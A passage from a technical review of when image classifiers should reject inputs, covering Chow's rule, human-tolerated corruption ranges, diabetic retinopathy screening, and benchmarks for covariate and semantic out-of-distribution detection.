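| 4 | 99% | 57% |

Chow's rule accepts or rejects each input separately, so it can accept some inputs and reject others at the same level of corruption. At s = 2 and c = 0.2, the system rejects x = 1, where the top probability is 0.62, but answers at x = 3.5, where it is 0.84. It answers a fifth of the inputs at this noise level and gets 86% of those right. Labelling every input at s = 2 as "reject" would count all of these answers as mistakes, while labelling every input as "accept" would penalize the system for sensibly declining the other four fifths. The rule also rejects 4% of uncorrupted inputs because they fall too close to zero.

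Whether the system should answer depends on the cost of rejecting an image as well as on the noise. At c = 0.4 the system answers at x = 1, because 0.62 is above 0.6. Two clinics with the same camera, classifier and photograph could reasonably disagree about whether to reject the photograph if one has a dermatologist on site and the other sends patients to the next city.

The rule doesn't need a full set of probabilities. With c = 0.2, a system only has to know whether the top probability is above or below 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision is the same at 0.88 and 0.96. But corruption can make the system wrong about which side of 0.8 the probability is on. If the classifier trained at s = 0 applies the rule with its old probabilities to inputs at s = 2, it rejects 6% of them instead of 80%. *The Data Replication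 Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain significant errors. A system that relies on its own confidence is therefore least able to reject damaged inputs when it hasn't learned to allow for that kind of damage.

### People as the reference

Nobody knows p(y|x) for real photographs, so researchers often judge by eye whether a corrupted image still contains the evidence the task needs. *SwordBench* dropped the highest corruption level on that basis, and *Know What You do not Know* (2025), a study of how well vision-language models report their own uncertainty, leaves out zoom blur and motion blur because they may change what a picture means. These exclusions are sensible, but another team might choose different ones.

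In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) replaced this judgement with an experiment. About 2,000 people decided whether photographs shown for a fifth of a second each contained a car. Software had altered the photographs in eight ways, and Hu and colleagues measured each alteration by its visual change, from 0 (no visible loss of quality) to 1 (no visual information left). For each kind of alteration, they looked for the visual change at which human accuracy fell significantly below accuracy on the originals. Visual changes up to that point make up the human-tolerated range.

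| Alteration | End of tolerated range, ImageNet | End of tolerated range, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | not tested |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | not tested |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | not tested |

People could still spot a car in a photograph that, by this measure, defocus blur had almost entirely degraded, but a much smaller change from colour jitter reduced their accuracy. The limits were lower on the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10, and Hu and colleagues conclude that a limit measured on one collection of images doesn't transfer to another. It wouldn't transfer to another task either, because a person who can tell through heavy blur that a photograph shows a car may be unable to name the make.

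Hu and colleagues require a system's accuracy within the tolerated range to be no lower than on the original images. ResNet50 narrowly failed this test for Gaussian noise. Its estimated accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, but a system passes only if the data show that it meets the requirement, and they couldn't rule out a loss of about 1.5 points.

The human-tolerated range ends where people start to do worse, well before the evidence is gone. In the toy example, that would be where accuracy first drops noticeably below 97.7%. A system that rejected every image beyond that point would discard many that people can still classify fairly well.

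Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, locate the other end. They used an existing collection of human answers to distorted pictures of objects in 16 categories, with 65 combinations of distortion and strength. For each combination they converted accuracy a to its logit, ln(a/(1 − a)), and calculated

Δ = (mean logit, distorted − mean logit, undistorted) / standard deviation of the undistorted logits.

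If the mean logit falls from 2.94 (about 95% accuracy) to 1.10 (about 75%) and the standard deviation is 0.4, Δ is −4.6. The scale depends only on how much harder people find the task, so a low-pass filter and a scrambled outline can be at the same level even though they look nothing alike.

Xu and colleagues clustered the scores into four groups, which they call reference, near-OOD, far-OOD and extreme-OOD. These names refer to how difficult the task was for people, not to any model's training data. People did significantly better than chance in 54 of the 65 combinations, and the extreme-OOD group consists of the combinations where they did no better than guessing.

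People's mistakes are further evidence that little class information remains in the extreme group. Under mild distortion, people tended to misclassify the same pictures and often gave the same wrong answer, so the pictures still contained cues, some of them misleading. In the extreme group this agreement almost disappeared. Xu and colleagues infer that no meaningful class information was left, and they exclude the group from their comparison of models with people. The exclusion is justified for that comparison, but it is weaker as a general limit, because each combination had only four participants and failing to beat chance in a significance test doesn't prove that people saw nothing. The far-OOD group, where a practical boundary would probably lie, is also the least sharply defined of the four, which Xu and colleagues attribute to how few combinations fall there.

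### When people are the wrong reference

A measured human limit applies to the people tested and the conditions of the experiment. Showing an image for a fifth of a second is a fair test of quick recognition but a poor guide to what a dermatologist could find in a magnified photograph with no time limit. A crowd worker's limit would also be a strange standard for a diagnosis that takes years of training. Testing people trained for the task under realistic conditions would solve both problems.

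The harder problem is that a network can use evidence in an image that is nearly useless to a person. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, which measured corruption by visible change, collected answers from 7,718 people. No network matched human accuracy over the whole range, but under Gaussian noise the three most robust networks were more accurate than people once the visible change passed 0.85.

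The gap between people and networks is larger in *LAION-C*. Its photographs show objects from 16 classes, so guessing gives 6.25% accuracy. In a laboratory, 19 people had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture. When overlapping geometric shapes hid most of the object, the best person averaged 40.4% accuracy over the five levels of the distortion, and the best network averaged 81.0%. With stickers cut from other photographs, the figures were 35.7% and 53.4%. If pictures that people cannot recognise counted as unreadable, they would include many that the network classified correctly.

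Li, Klein and colleagues also measured what was left in the pictures more directly. They took a large vision transformer and trained it further on about 336,000 images with the same distortions. If a network can learn to classify the distorted images, the evidence must still be there. On vertical lines, a distortion that redraws the picture as short strokes of colour, accuracy at the strongest level rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. The low first figure was a failure of robustness, and the pictures themselves were fine. Stickers were another matter:

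| Distortion and level | Share of object covered | Accuracy after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric shapes, level 3 | 85.4% | 93.6% |
| Stickers, level 3 | 86.2% | 63.7% |
| Geometric shapes, level 5 | 93.2% | 73.7% |
| Stickers, level 5 | 91.6% | 14.3% |

The two distortions cover almost the same share of the object, but the network could recover far more from objects covered by shapes than from those covered by stickers. The stickers may do more harm because they are pieces of real photographs, which add false clues as well as hiding true ones. Whatever the reason, the covered area is a poor measure of lost evidence, so a rule such as "reject if ink covers more than half the mole" would be unreliable.

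High accuracy after further training shows that evidence survived, but low accuracy only suggests that it is gone, because another network or more careful training might still find some. Li, Klein and colleagues acknowledge that further gains might be possible.

High accuracy doesn't show what kind of evidence survived the artefact. Li, Klein and colleagues suspect that networks do well on images partly covered by stickers in part because they use the background that is still visible. Open water makes "boat" more likely even when the boat is hidden, so it is valid evidence for estimating p(y|x). Sun-damaged skin around a blot may likewise raise the odds of melanoma, but a patient who asks about a mole expects a diagnosis based on the mole. Deciding whether background counts as evidence is part of specifying the task, and accuracy alone can't settle it.

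Using the model under test as the reference avoids the need for people but creates a worse problem, because it confuses lost evidence with a weak model. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) studies whether vision-language models make mistakes because they can't make out the picture or because they lack the relevant knowledge. To get examples of poor visual evidence, the researchers corrupt a picture in steps and keep the first version that the model no longer recognizes. This suits the study's purpose, but that version, like a picture at the failure point in *CNS-Bench*, may still contain enough evidence for a stronger model. By the same procedure, many of the vertical-line pictures would count as lacking visual evidence before the further training and as clear afterwards.

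Human limits are still the right standard for deciding whether to pass a rejected image to a person, because that person must be able to read it. If neither the person nor the network can read the image, passing it on only adds delay, and the system should request a new one. If the network can read an image that no person can, whether to accept its answer depends on whether someone has to be able to check it. A photo-sorting app could accept the answer, but a clinic that requires a doctor to confirm every diagnosis could not.

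### Ungradable photographs in eye screening

Eye clinics made this kind of decision long before they used neural networks. Diabetes can damage the retina (diabetic retinopathy), and early treatment can prevent blindness. Screening programmes therefore photograph the retinas of people with diabetes, and trained graders look for damage. Graders label photographs that are too poor to judge "ungradable".

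*Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* reports that screening programmes in many high-income countries refer patients with ungradable photographs to an eye department, as they do patients with sight-threatening disease. These programmes use fixed cameras and trained staff, and they dilate the pupil with drops. In poorer countries, field workers often photograph undilated pupils with handheld cameras, which reportedly cuts the share of gradable photographs by about 20%. Places with the fewest specialists can therefore have the most referrals unrelated to disease.

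Such a referral can be hard on patients in Thailand, which has about 1,500 ophthalmologists, half of them working in Bangkok, for some 4.5 million people with diabetes, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*. Most of the patients live 100 km or more from the provincial hospitals where eye doctors usually practise. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used a neural network to detect diabetic eye disease. They found that conditions in and around the clinics affected both the network's performance and the nurses' work, which a test on a curated set of sharp photographs would miss.

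Chow's rule needs adjusting here because it treats all errors as equally bad, and missing a disease that blinds people is much worse than sending a healthy person to hospital. Suppose, with invented figures, that one patient in ten needs treatment and that a clinic considers a missed case 20 times as bad as a trip to hospital. A useless photograph leaves the patient's risk at 10%. Sending the patient home then has an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2 trips, and a referral has a loss of one, so the clinic should refer. If the hospital is so far away that a missed case is only 8 times as bad as the trip, the expected loss from going home is 0.8 trips, and the clinic should send the patient home even though the photograph is just as unreadable.

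The 10% may also be wrong. If diseased eyes are harder to photograph, patients with ungradable photographs are at higher risk than average, and the failed photograph is itself a reason to refer them. When a photograph is partly readable, serious damage in one clear patch is enough to justify a referral, but a healthy-looking patch can't rule out damage elsewhere. How much of the image a grader needs therefore depends on what the readable part shows, and a quality gate can't take this into account if it checks the photograph before anyone looks for disease.

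Clinics can also retake the photograph, an easier option that Chow's rule leaves out. In the toy example, if the clinic repeats a reading at s = 2 with independent corruption of the same strength, averaging the two readings halves the variance of the added noise and raises the best possible accuracy from 68.6% to about 75%. Removing the cause of the corruption would raise it to 97.7%. Darkening the room or cleaning the lens may therefore help more than retaking the photograph several times under the same conditions. Neither will help much if the patient has a cataract, which clouds the eye itself, and the clinic must again choose between sending the patient on a long journey and leaving the eye unexamined.

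## Deciding by the type of shift

Chow's rule needs label probabilities that nobody knows for real photographs. It is simpler to label test images by the kind of change they have undergone, regardless of the classifier's output. Researchers agree that a system should reject new classes, but they disagree about known classes whose appearance has changed. Under one rule, the system should accept all four inked photographs of the mole, even the one in which ink hides it completely, and reject only photographs of something else, such as a burn. Under the opposite rule, it should also reject the inked photographs, even the one with a dot at the edge of the frame.

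Both rules are easy to apply to a test set because they require only an image's class and origin. They don't measure how much evidence is left in the image, and they work only if a change of class can be told apart from a change of appearance.

### Accepting every image of a known class

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* introduced the first rule as a test setting in 2022. In this setting, a detector should accept ordinary and covariate-shifted images of the known classes and reject images of new classes.

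Zhang and colleagues ran this test on ImageNet-1K. They left the reject group of their standard benchmark unchanged and added three kinds of shifted images to the accept group: 10,000 images drawn evenly from the 75 versions in ImageNet-C, all of ImageNet-R (drawings, cartoons and other renditions of known classes), and all of ImageNetV2, a later attempt to collect photographs in the same way as the original ImageNet. The table shows AUROC before and after the addition. The detector SHE compares an image's features with patterns stored from the training data.

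| Detector | Near-OOD, before | Near-OOD, after | Far-OOD, before | Far-OOD, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 76.0% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 72.3% |
| GradNorm | 73.0% | 62.7% | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| SHE | 73.8% | 61.2% | 90.9% | 83.0% |

Most detectors in the benchmark lost more than ten points on near-OOD images. The figures understate the problem, because almost half of the enlarged accept group still consists of ordinary images. ImageNet-R has 30,000 images and ImageNetV2 has 10,000, so there are 50,000 shifted images alongside 45,000 ordinary ones. The AUROC for a mixed group is the weighted average of the AUROCs for its parts, so the maximum-probability detector's near-OOD AUROC on the shifted images alone must be about

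(60.8 × 95 − 76.0 × 45) / 50 ≈ 47%.

This is slightly worse than guessing. Slightly more than half the time, a drawing of a known animal scored as more unusual than a photograph of something new.

The losses are not an argument against the rule itself, because better detectors can recover part of them. The score of MOS, a method that sorts the classes into broader groups during training, fell only from 72.9% to 66.2%, which implies about 60% on the shifted images. AugMix, a robustness method that trains the classifier on mixtures of distorted copies, raised SHE's near-OOD AUROC from 61.2% to 69.7% but left its far-OOD AUROC unchanged. In *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) adjust text prompts for both the known classes and what lies outside them, and report near-OOD gains of 15.26% and 18.88% over earlier methods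 on two full-spectrum benchmarks.

The classifier's accuracy is a stronger argument against it. Accuracy on the enlarged accept group fell from 76.2% to 54.4%, which by the same arithmetic means about 35% on the shifted images. Zhang and colleagues object that rejecting such images discards answers that may be correct, but only about a third of the answers here were correct. Rejecting the rest would have spared the user wrong answers, yet the rule counts those rejections as false alarms too.

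### Known classes at severity 5

In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply the rule even to the most severe corruption in ImageNet-C. They corrupt every test image at level 5, which *SwordBench* left out as too severe, and still count all images of known classes as in-distribution. They corrupt the new classes as well, reasoning that bad weather or a faulty sensor affects everything the camera sees. For a self-driving car, for example, fog obscures both familiar and unfamiliar vehicles.

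With ImageNet as the training data, they averaged AUROC over fifteen corruptions and five collections of new classes:

| Detector | Clean images | All images at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 86.9% | 72.8% |
| ODIN | 81.9% | 80.0% |
| GradNorm | 57.3% | 77.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 75.9% | 37.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 80.6% | 26.3% |
| ViM | 87.6% | 30.3% |
| DART | 96.1% | 89.1% |

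Nearest neighbours, Mahalanobis and ViM compare an image with features or statistics stored from clean training images. Under heavy corruption they did far worse than guessing, scoring images of known classes as more unusual than images of new ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that the stored information no longer matches the shifted images.

Their own method, DART, doesn't use the training data as a reference. It keeps two running averages of the network's features, called prototypes, one for images it takes to be of known classes and one for images it takes to be new. Each image gets a relative distance score,

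RDS(x) = 1 − d_known / (d_known + d_new),

where d_known and d_new are its distances to the two prototypes. An image at distance 2 from the known prototype and 6 from the new one scores 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. High scores mean "ordinary" here. DART splits the first batch of images into two groups by maximum probability and averages each group to get the first prototypes. For each later batch, it splits the images by RDS, discards outliers, and moves the prototypes a fifth of the way towards the new group averages. Every tenth batch, it uses maximum probability to check whether the prototypes have swapped places. The final score is an average over several layers of the network.

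An AUROC of 89% shows that DART can still separate the two groups at level 5, but the classifier may be unable to identify the object in an image even when DART is right to accept it. With contrast corruption at this level, a conformal method found no plausible label for three quarters of images.

DART also depends on known and new classes being corrupted equally. When Lee and colleagues corrupted known classes at severity level 5 and new ones at level 1 or 3, the AUROC was 0.29% and 0.36% respectively, meaning that DART separated the groups almost perfectly but reversed them. They suspect that the known images got lower maximum probabilities than the less corrupted new ones, so the check for swapped prototypes failed to correct this. They consider such a difference in severity unlikely when all images come from the same environment. That is reasonable for fog, but ink, a thumbprint on the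 lens or a shaky hand affects one photograph at a time. A clinic could easily receive a badly blurred photograph of a mole and a sharp one of a burn, and a detector with this fault would accept the burn and reject the mole.

Performance also depends on the share of images in each batch that come from new classes, which was half in the main tests. In a separate test with a ResNet-50, the AUROC fell from 96.5% with an even split to 70.3% when only one image in ten was new. Starting with five evenly split batches and updating the prototypes more slowly brought it back to 96.2%, but an engineer can't easily assemble balanced batches without already knowing which images are new.

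### Rejecting every change of appearance

The opposite rule treats an image of a known class as out-of-distribution (OOD) once its appearance leaves the training distribution. *Generalized ODIN* (2020), by Yen-Chang Hsu and colleagues, is an early example. It separates semantic from non-semantic shift, but treats both as something to detect, and aims to do so without learning from any OOD images. The rule suits that aim because the training data alone determine what the system should accept, so nobody has to list the fog, faults and new classes it might meet.

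Safety is another reason for the rule. Engineers usually measure a classifier's accuracy on images from the training distribution, and that figure is weak evidence of its accuracy on other images. A system reported to be 76% accurate would mislead its users if it kept answering in conditions where it was right only 35% of the time.

However, the rule rejects far too much if it is applied strictly. ImageNetV2 was an attempt to repeat ImageNet's collection procedure, and Zhang and colleagues still class it as covariate-shifted. Photographs from a new hospital with a different camera would differ from the training data at least as much, so a strict detector would reject all of them. In practice, somebody has to decide how much change to tolerate, so the rule depends on a severity threshold as well as the type of shift.

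### What ImageNet-OOD isolates

If existing detectors reacted mainly to changes in appearance, they might suit the second rule better than the first. Earlier test sets couldn't show whether they did, because the new classes often came from other sources and so also looked different. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) introduced a collection to separate the two, with images of new classes that look as much like ImageNet-1K photographs as possible.

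They started from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-1K was drawn, so that both sets of images were collected the same way. They removed the ImageNet-1K classes and every category above or below them in the WordNet hierarchy of concepts. For example, they removed "frozen dessert" because it includes "ice cream", a known class. They also removed all living things, because the hierarchy handles them inconsistently. It doesn't place "cattle" under "herbivore", for instance, although pictures of herbivores include cattle. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can visually distinguish from the known ones, which excluded "viola" because it looks too much like "violin", and another 6 hours removing mislabelled images. The result has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

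Yang and colleagues compared these images with those in ImageNet-R, which show known classes in unusual styles. They divided each collection into 100 subsets by distance to the nearest ImageNet-1K image, measured with a network trained without labels on other images. At the same distance, three newer detectors (Energy, ViM and ReAct) flagged known classes in unusual styles more readily than new classes.

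In another example, a classifier recognized an ostrich with nearly 100% confidence, and Energy, ViM and ReAct all scored the photograph as more ordinary than 99% of the new-class images. After a simple zoom, the classifier still recognized the ostrich with 98% confidence, but ViM and ReAct scored the photograph as more ordinary than only 62% and 61% of the new-class images. This is only one photograph, but the same pattern appears in averages over 13 networks. The table gives the AUROC for telling ImageNet-OOD images from different accept groups, including ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings of known classes.

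| Detector | Ordinary ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 79.8% | 55.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 51.5% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| ASH | 79.5% | 51.5% | 46.2% | 41.8% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 46.4% | 35.9% | 31.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8% | 43.6% | 37.8% | 30.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 59.3% | 39.7% | 36.9% | 26.3% |

Every detector scored below 50% on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, so more often than not they rated a drawing of a known object as more unusual than a photograph of a new one. Maximum probability scored 48.0% on ImageNet-R, close to the 47% calculated above from the OpenOOD figures, although the two results use different new classes.

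Newer detectors lost most of their advantage over maximum probability when the new classes looked like ordinary ImageNet photographs. On OpenImage-O, a collection from another source, ASH beat maximum probability by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH was 0.3 points behind, and no detector beat maximum probability by more than 0.9. Part of the earlier progress may therefore have come from detecting a change in image source.

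Even so, the detectors can't be relied on to reject every change in appearance. Yang and colleagues also ran seven detectors on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing and so have no in-distribution. The AUROC for new classes was close to 50%, as it should be. But the detectors flagged strongly blurred images as unusual and scored noisy images as more ordinary than clean ones. This suggests that some of the response comes from simple image statistics that pass through any network, trained or not. A detector with this bias would reject one kind of damage and accept another, depending on how each affects its score.

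### Two benchmarks with opposite findings

IS-OOD, which measures shift in CLIP's features, seems to contradict this result, because most detectors responded mainly to semantic shift on its real photographs.

The main difference is how drastic the changes are. IS-OOD's real photographs include few radical changes of style, whereas ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch consist of them. IS-OOD's generated images have more drastic styles, and most detectors flagged them more easily as covariate shift increased, so the results on the two benchmarks are more similar there. The effect was largest for Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours, which also have the lowest AUROCs against sketches in the table above.

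IS-OOD also compares each group of shifted images with ordinary ImageNet photographs and measures the change in AUROC per level of shift, while ImageNet-OOD supplies new classes to compare directly with known classes in an altered style. A detector's AUROC can rise steeply with each level of semantic shift, and the detector can still score a sketch of a dog as more unusual than a photograph of a new object because the sketch has moved much further along the covariate scale. A level of semantic shift in IS-OOD isn't equivalent to a level of covariate shift, so comparing the two slopes doesn't show which type of shift has more effect overall.

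The finding that detectors are "more sensitive to covariate shift" therefore holds for drawings, renditions and some corruptions at the strengths found in those collections, but not for every change of camera or background.

### How training labels decide what counts as semantic

Both labelling rules assume that an image's class is separate from its appearance. Yang and colleagues noticed a problem with this assumption while choosing classes. A classifier trained on dogs and vehicles could equally be described as a classifier of animals and vehicles. A cat is a new class under the first description, but a known class with an unusual appearance under the second. They therefore treated each ImageNet-1K class as the broadest category that still separates it from the others, and removed anything that fell inside those categories.

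Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic or Covariate?*, turn the problem into a theorem. They are the team behind IS-OOD, but here they define semantic shift from the training labels instead of CLIP's features. Each known class i has an average feature vector μ_i. The semantic space S contains all the directions in which these averages differ:

S = span{μ_i − μ_j}.

The covariate space contains the remaining directions, in which all class averages are the same. Suppose a lesion classifier uses two features, border irregularity and brightness, and the averages are (4, 5) for malignant moles and (1, 5) for benign ones. The difference is (3, 0), so irregularity is semantic and brightness is covariate. If photographs of malignant moles showed more ink than those of benign ones, ink would also be semantic, because its average would differ between the classes.

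With k classes, the semantic space has at most k − 1 dimensions. A classifier that separates only malignant from benign moles therefore has a one-dimensional semantic space, however many features the network computes.

#### The theorem

By the theorem, a linear classifier trained on the known classes gives two groups of inputs the same distribution of outputs if their averages have the same position in S. In the example, malignant moles photographed in near darkness, with an average of (4, −5), would get the same distribution of outputs as well-lit malignant moles, and so would a new disease with that average. Brightness doesn't help separate the two training classes, so the usual penalty on large weights drives its weight to zero.

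The proof relies on strong simplifications. Each class, known or new, must have a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction, and a linear classifier must be able to separate the known classes. Long and colleagues also assume that the average predicted probability is equal for all classes throughout training, and that each weight has the same sign as the covariance between its feature and the predicted probability. The equal spread matters because if malignant moles varied more in brightness than benign ones, very dark and very bright photographs would both suggest malignancy, even with equal averages, and a nonlinear classifier could learn this.

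They tested the result on artificial data with four features. The four known classes had averages of (±σ, ±σ, σ, σ), so the first two features were semantic and the last two covariate. After training, the weights on the semantic features were about 1.19 in size, and those on the covariate features were at most 0.003. Three detectors based on the classifier's output then had to tell a new group from the class at (σ, σ, σ, σ). When the new group had the same semantic position as that class, their AUROCs were 50.6% to 51.8%, even when both covariate features changed from σ to −σ. When the first feature changed from σ to 0, the AUROCs were 73.4% to 79.7%. The detectors therefore performed close to chance on the covariate change, although it was almost three times as large as the semantic change (2.8σ against σ).

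#### The dog-breed experiment

Long and colleagues tried the same idea on real photographs. ImageNet-1K has 126 breeds of dog. They trained one ResNet-18 network to tell 100 of these breeds apart and another to recognize 100 objects, with all 100 breeds merged into a single "dog" class. They then used each network with ten detectors to flag photographs of the other 26 breeds. The table gives the AUROC for four of these detectors. "Relative Mahalanobis" compares the distance to the nearest class with the distance to the training data as a whole.

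| Detector | Breeds separate, new breed | Breeds merged, new breed | Breeds merged, new object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 73.2% | 50.8% | 82.4% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 75.4% | 48.4% | 81.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 74.1% | 50.0% | 77.4% |
| GradNorm | 61.0% | 52.3% | 66.7% |

If beagles are missing from the training set, they are a new class for the first network but still belong to the second network's dog class. Both networks had seen photographs of the same 100 breeds, but only the first was trained to tell them apart. The detectors could still flag new kinds of objects when the breeds were merged, so the second network hadn't simply learned poor features. The same cause probably explains why Li and colleagues couldn't detect dogs with a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks.

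#### Where the definitions cross

The theorem and ImageNet-OOD seem to conflict because they rely on different definitions of covariate shift. If covariate shift can't affect the classifier's output, as the theorem states, detectors based on that output shouldn't respond to sketches, yet in ImageNet-OOD they do. Yang and colleagues count a sketch of an ostrich as covariate-shifted because it is still an ostrich. By Long and colleagues' definition, the sketch has undergone a semantic shift if the missing colour and texture move its features along a direction that separates the known classes. The merged-breed network shows the reverse case, where a new breed has a new name but hardly any shift in the semantic space.

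The definition by Long and colleagues is a better guide than class names to which inputs a detector can catch, but it is a poor rule for labelling a safety test. They propose testing detectors only on new classes that lie at least a set distance from every known class in the semantic space, which they call "Tractable OOD". This makes comparisons fairer because no detector is given an impossible task. It also removes the most dangerous inputs from the test. The test would leave out a rare skin cancer that matches benign moles in the one direction the lesion classifier uses, even though the classifier would confidently label it benign and the patient would be sent home. A clinic needs to know about that failure, even if no score computed from the classifier's output could prevent it.

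### Detectors that use more than the classifier's output

Long and colleagues state as a corollary that a new class with the same semantic position as a known one is intractable for any post-hoc detector. The theorem doesn't support so broad a claim, because it concerns the classifier's output, and some post-hoc detectors also use the features from which that output is computed. In the four-feature experiment, a Mahalanobis detector applied directly to the features would easily detect a shift of 2.8σ for any reasonably large σ. Long and colleagues excluded such detectors from that experiment because they considered direct access to the true features a form of cheating.

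The dog experiment also included feature-based detectors, but relative Mahalanobis and nearest neighbours did no better than guessing either. By the end of the network, information about breed had apparently been lost, or obscured by other variation. The theorem didn't guarantee this result, which was observed in one kind of network trained in one way.

Earlier layers may retain information that the last ones discard. Lee and colleagues found that noise reduced the ability to separate known from new classes more in the deeper layers, while defocus blur reduced it more in the early ones. No single layer was reliable across corruptions, so DART averages several. A Mahalanobis detector that combined several layers also beat the single-layer version on their clean images, by 86.9% to 80.6% with ImageNet and 86.4% to 70.0% with CIFAR-100.

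Zhang and colleagues found instead that the multi-layer version did worse on all four of their standard benchmarks. The choice of test images may explain the disagreement. One of the collections that Lee and colleagues used with CIFAR-100 consists of LSUN scenes shrunk to a tiny size. Zhang and colleagues exclude a resized version of LSUN because obvious artefacts in its images make detection trivial. Early layers respond to edges and textures, so they could pick up these artefacts without detecting anything new in the scene. A good result with early layers is therefore convincing only if the known and new images come from the same source and have been processed in the same way.

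Another option is to use a separate model trained on different data. DINOv2 learned its features without class labels, so merging dog breeds in the task's training set would not train it to ignore the differences between them. When Zhang and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on DINOv2's features, they detected both near-OOD and far-OOD images better than with a fully supervised network of the same design, in both the standard and full-spectrum tests. They didn't test merged classes, so it is unknown whether DINOv2 would have prevented the failure in the dog-breed experiment.

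A model that can detect more differences between inputs can also detect more harmless ones. Features detailed enough to separate a beagle from a husky may also separate photographs taken with different cameras or in different seasons. For the lesion classifier, a separate model could detect ink that the classifier's output doesn't reflect. It might flag both the dot at the edge of the frame and the blot over the mole. If both were labeled "covariate", the clinic couldn't use the label to decide which photograph to retake.

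## Deciding by whether the model fails

A clinic can also decide by whether the classifier's diagnosis is correct. The system should accept the photograph with the dot if the classifier diagnoses the mole correctly, and reject the one with the blot if the blot leads to a wrong diagnosis. Under a similar rule for a stream of photographs, a shift is harmful only if it raises the average error beyond a stated tolerance. The two rules can give different results, because a stream with an acceptable average error may include photographs that no system should diagnose.

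### Accept if f(x) = y

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, set out the rule for single images and call it model-specific OOD detection. If f(x) is the classifier's answer for a test image and y is the true class, the labelling rule is

accept if f(x) = y; reject if f(x) ≠ y.

All images of new classes go into the reject group, because the classifier has no correct answer for them. Images of known classes, whether corrupted or ordinary, go there only when the classifier gets them wrong. This rule determines only which rejections count as correct. A deployed system doesn't know the true label, so it still needs an OOD score and a threshold. Averly and Chao set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of the ordinary images that the classifier gets right.

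The two rules based on the type of shift are special cases of deciding by whether the model fails. Full-spectrum detection would be the same rule if the classifier never made a mistake on known classes. *Generalized ODIN* would be the same if the classifier were always right about ordinary images and always wrong about shifted ones. Real classifiers fall in between. On ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings and other renditions, an ordinary ResNet50 gets 36.2% of images right, and a ResNet50 trained with CLIP's captions gets 60.6%.

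The rule extends selective classification, in which a classifier may decline to answer. Researchers judge such a system by its coverage (the share of inputs it answers) and by the error rate among its answers. Researchers in the closely related field of failure detection look for scores that separate a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones. Averly and Chao describe selective classification as a way to reject uncertain images from the training distribution. They credit Xia and Bouganis (2022) with extending it to images from new classes, and they extend it further to covariate-shifted images.

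### Which mistakes the detectors catch

Averly and Chao tested five post-hoc detectors on six ImageNet classifiers. They used ordinary photographs, eight collections of images from new classes, and four collections of shifted images, including ImageNet-R. They concluded that the more robust a classifier is, the easier it is to detect its mistakes on shifted images. The table lists the classifiers in order of accuracy and gives results for the maximum-probability detector on ImageNet-R. "Robust ResNet50" was trained for longer and with more image augmentation.

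| Classifier | Accuracy | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | F1 | F1 if every image is accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 33.1% | 51.8% | 10.6% | 62.3% | 49.7% |
| ResNet50 | 36.2% | 65.8% | 14.2% | 69.8% | 53.2% |
| ResNet152 | 41.3% | 66.4% | 13.8% | 73.7% | 58.5% |
| Robust ResNet50 | 42.8% | 69.7% | 15.0% | 75.4% | 59.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 44.0% | 81.0% | 19.0% | 78.9% | 61.1% |
| CLIP-ResNet50 | 60.6% | 38.3% | 6.1% | 80.3% | 75.5% |

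Their conclusion is based on the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of accepted images that the classifier got right and the share of correctly classified images that the detector accepted. F1 rises with the classifier's accuracy even if the detector accepts every image. In that case F1 is 2a/(1 + a), where a is the accuracy, and the last column gives this value.

The conclusion holds up reasonably well for the first five classifiers. The detection rate climbs from 51.8% to 81.0% as accuracy rises, although false alarms also increase. The CLIP classifier, the most robust of the six, is the exception. It has the highest F1, but this is less than five points above the F1 of accepting everything. At the chosen threshold, the detector catches only 38.3% of CLIP's mistakes, the lowest rate of the six.

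The other main finding is that maximum probability, the simplest of the five scores, often does best at separating right answers from wrong ones. These are the results for the ordinary ResNet50:

| Detector | Detection rate, ordinary images | Detection rate, ImageNet-R | False-alarm rate, ImageNet-R | F1, ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 38.3% | 65.8% | 14.2% | 69.8% |
| Maximum logit | 29.3% | 95.0% | 49.0% | 63.8% |
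| Energy | 25.1% | 95.8% | 53.6% | 60.4% |
| ViM | 21.3% | 95.8% | 52.5% | 61.4% |
| GradNorm | 10.4% | 35.9% | 14.0% | 57.5% |

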